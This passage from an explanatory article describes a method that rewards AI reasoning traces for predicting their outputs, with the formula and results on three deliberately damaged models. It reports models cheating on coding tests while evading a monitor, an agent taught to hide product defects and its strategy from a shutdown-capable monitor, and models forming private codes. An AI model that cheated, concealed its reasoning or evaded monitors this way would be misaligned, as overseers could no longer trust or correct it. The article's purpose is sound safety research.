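Training the two models together could also lead them to develop a private code, as with the pairs of agents that could use "dog" for pictures of cats. Human checkers guard against this, and a few outside models that the developer never trains would too.

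A successor model could learn good habits from the helpful solutions. The sneaky ones would be bad training data because the game selects them for being wrong and persuasive, so the developer would have to keep careful records of which solutions are sneaky.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a reasoning trace for making the model's output easier to predict, whether that output is good or bad. A plan to cheat followed by cheating can earn as much reward as an honest plan followed by honest work, so unlike Google's accidental penalty, this reward gives the model no reason to hide a plan to cheat.

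For each prompt x, the model writes n traces, each followed by an output. The method then calculates how likely each output would be after its own trace and after each of the others. Output o_i, which followed trace z_i, earns

r_i = (1 / |o_i|) · [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) · Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

where |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.275), or about 1.07. If the probability is 0.8 after all four traces, the reward is zero, because this particular trace didn't help anyone predict the answer. Averaged over many attempts, the quantity inside the brackets estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known.

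Anwar and colleagues had earlier used mutual information during ordinary reinforcement learning to keep reasoning from getting worse. The new method is a separate training stage with no reward for solving the task. It caps the reward at the 75th percentile of each group, so training concentrates on the least informative traces.

It also limits how far the model can change the output it writes after a given trace. Without this limit, the model could raise its reward with a private code, such as starting a trace with "blue" before it cheats and "green" before it works honestly. In the original model, "blue" didn't lead to cheating, so the limit penalizes the new meaning.

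Across successive generations, the effect of that limit depends heavily on which model sets it, because the limit protects whatever meanings the starting model already has. If "watchers" already means graders in that model, the limit will help preserve that private meaning.

The reward also gives a model little reason to mention behaviour that never varies. If a model cheats the same way on every attempt at a problem, the cheating is equally predictable whether or not the trace mentions it, so mentioning it earns no extra reward. Baker and colleagues saw such cases during frontier training, when hacks like exiting a program before all its tests had run spread to nearly every training environment.

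#### Three deliberately damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested whether the method could repair models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor.

| Cause of the damage | Measure | Damaged model | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Monitorability on science questions, out of 4 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Training to evade a monitor | Attempts with cheating | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Training to evade a monitor | Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
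| Documents about monitoring | False denials of a product defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Documents about monitoring | False denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In the length-penalty test, GPT-OSS-120B was trained to write shorter traces, which lowered its combined score for legibility and coverage on graduate-level science questions from 3.79. The method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broad knowledge benchmark and 24% on competition mathematics. A plain reward for longer traces was competitive with the method in this test, so much of the gain may come from writing more.

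The coding test is stronger evidence. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to pass visible tests by cheating while evading a monitor. Before the repair, about 85% of all its attempts contained cheating that the monitor missed, and afterwards about 17% did. Correct programs rose from 11% to 49% of attempts. Traces also became more than four times as long, but rewarding length alone produced traces of about the same length in which the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. After the repair, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained.

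Without the limit on changed meanings, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but falsely flagged 20% of honest attempts, compared to 4% with the limit in place.

In the remaining test, GPT-OSS-120B acted as a customer-support agent. It was trained with a procedure from Haskins and colleagues, using invented documents that first taught it to conceal product defects and then described a monitor that could get it shut down. The documents contained no examples of hidden reasoning, but the model still learned to hide its strategy. The method reduced false denials that the monitor missed from about 34% of cases to under 2%, without lengthening the traces. The paper's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability fits this model much better than the other two.

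The method changed the models' behavior as well as their writing. In the coding test, most of the improvement came from the model writing traces that had already led it to correct code. A developer would welcome this, but could also lose evidence of what the model had been inclined to do.

#### Does it make reasoning readable?

Anwar and colleagues aim to put missing information back into the trace, and they treat legibility as a separate problem. The model itself calculates how well a trace predicts the output, so a trace that only the model understands could still earn a high reward. No sign of this appeared in the length-penalty test, where judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave the repaired traces higher scores. But 500 steps of repair may be too few for the model to develop a private language.

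The method therefore mainly affects how honest the reasoning is, meaning whether it matches what the model does next. The damaged coding model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that hard-coded the expected test results. After the repair, its reasoning more often described the program it actually wrote.

The method also takes more computing power. With eight attempts per prompt, it has to score 64 pairs of traces and outputs, and it would need much more computing power for agents that work through many steps. Traces roughly doubled in length on a set of ethical questions. The researchers found no meaningful change in controllability on the science questions after adjusting for length, so the method doesn't seem to have taught the model to control its reasoning. They haven't yet shown that the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

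Nobody has trained a successor on the repaired traces. Some of the benefit should carry over, because each example shows a model describing what it will do and then doing it. But a developer that keeps only honest, correct solutions will remove the traces in which a model admits to cheating. The successor would then see only honest plans and would have to infer that it should be just as open about dishonest ones. Its own reinforcement learning could also weaken its habit of stating its plans.

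A developer would probably have to repeat the method in every generation, and choosing the model that sets the limit would get harder each time. The newest model may already use some words with private meanings. An older model with plainer language may not be able to solve the hardest problems even after reading a good trace, so keeping the new model close to it could make the new model less capable.
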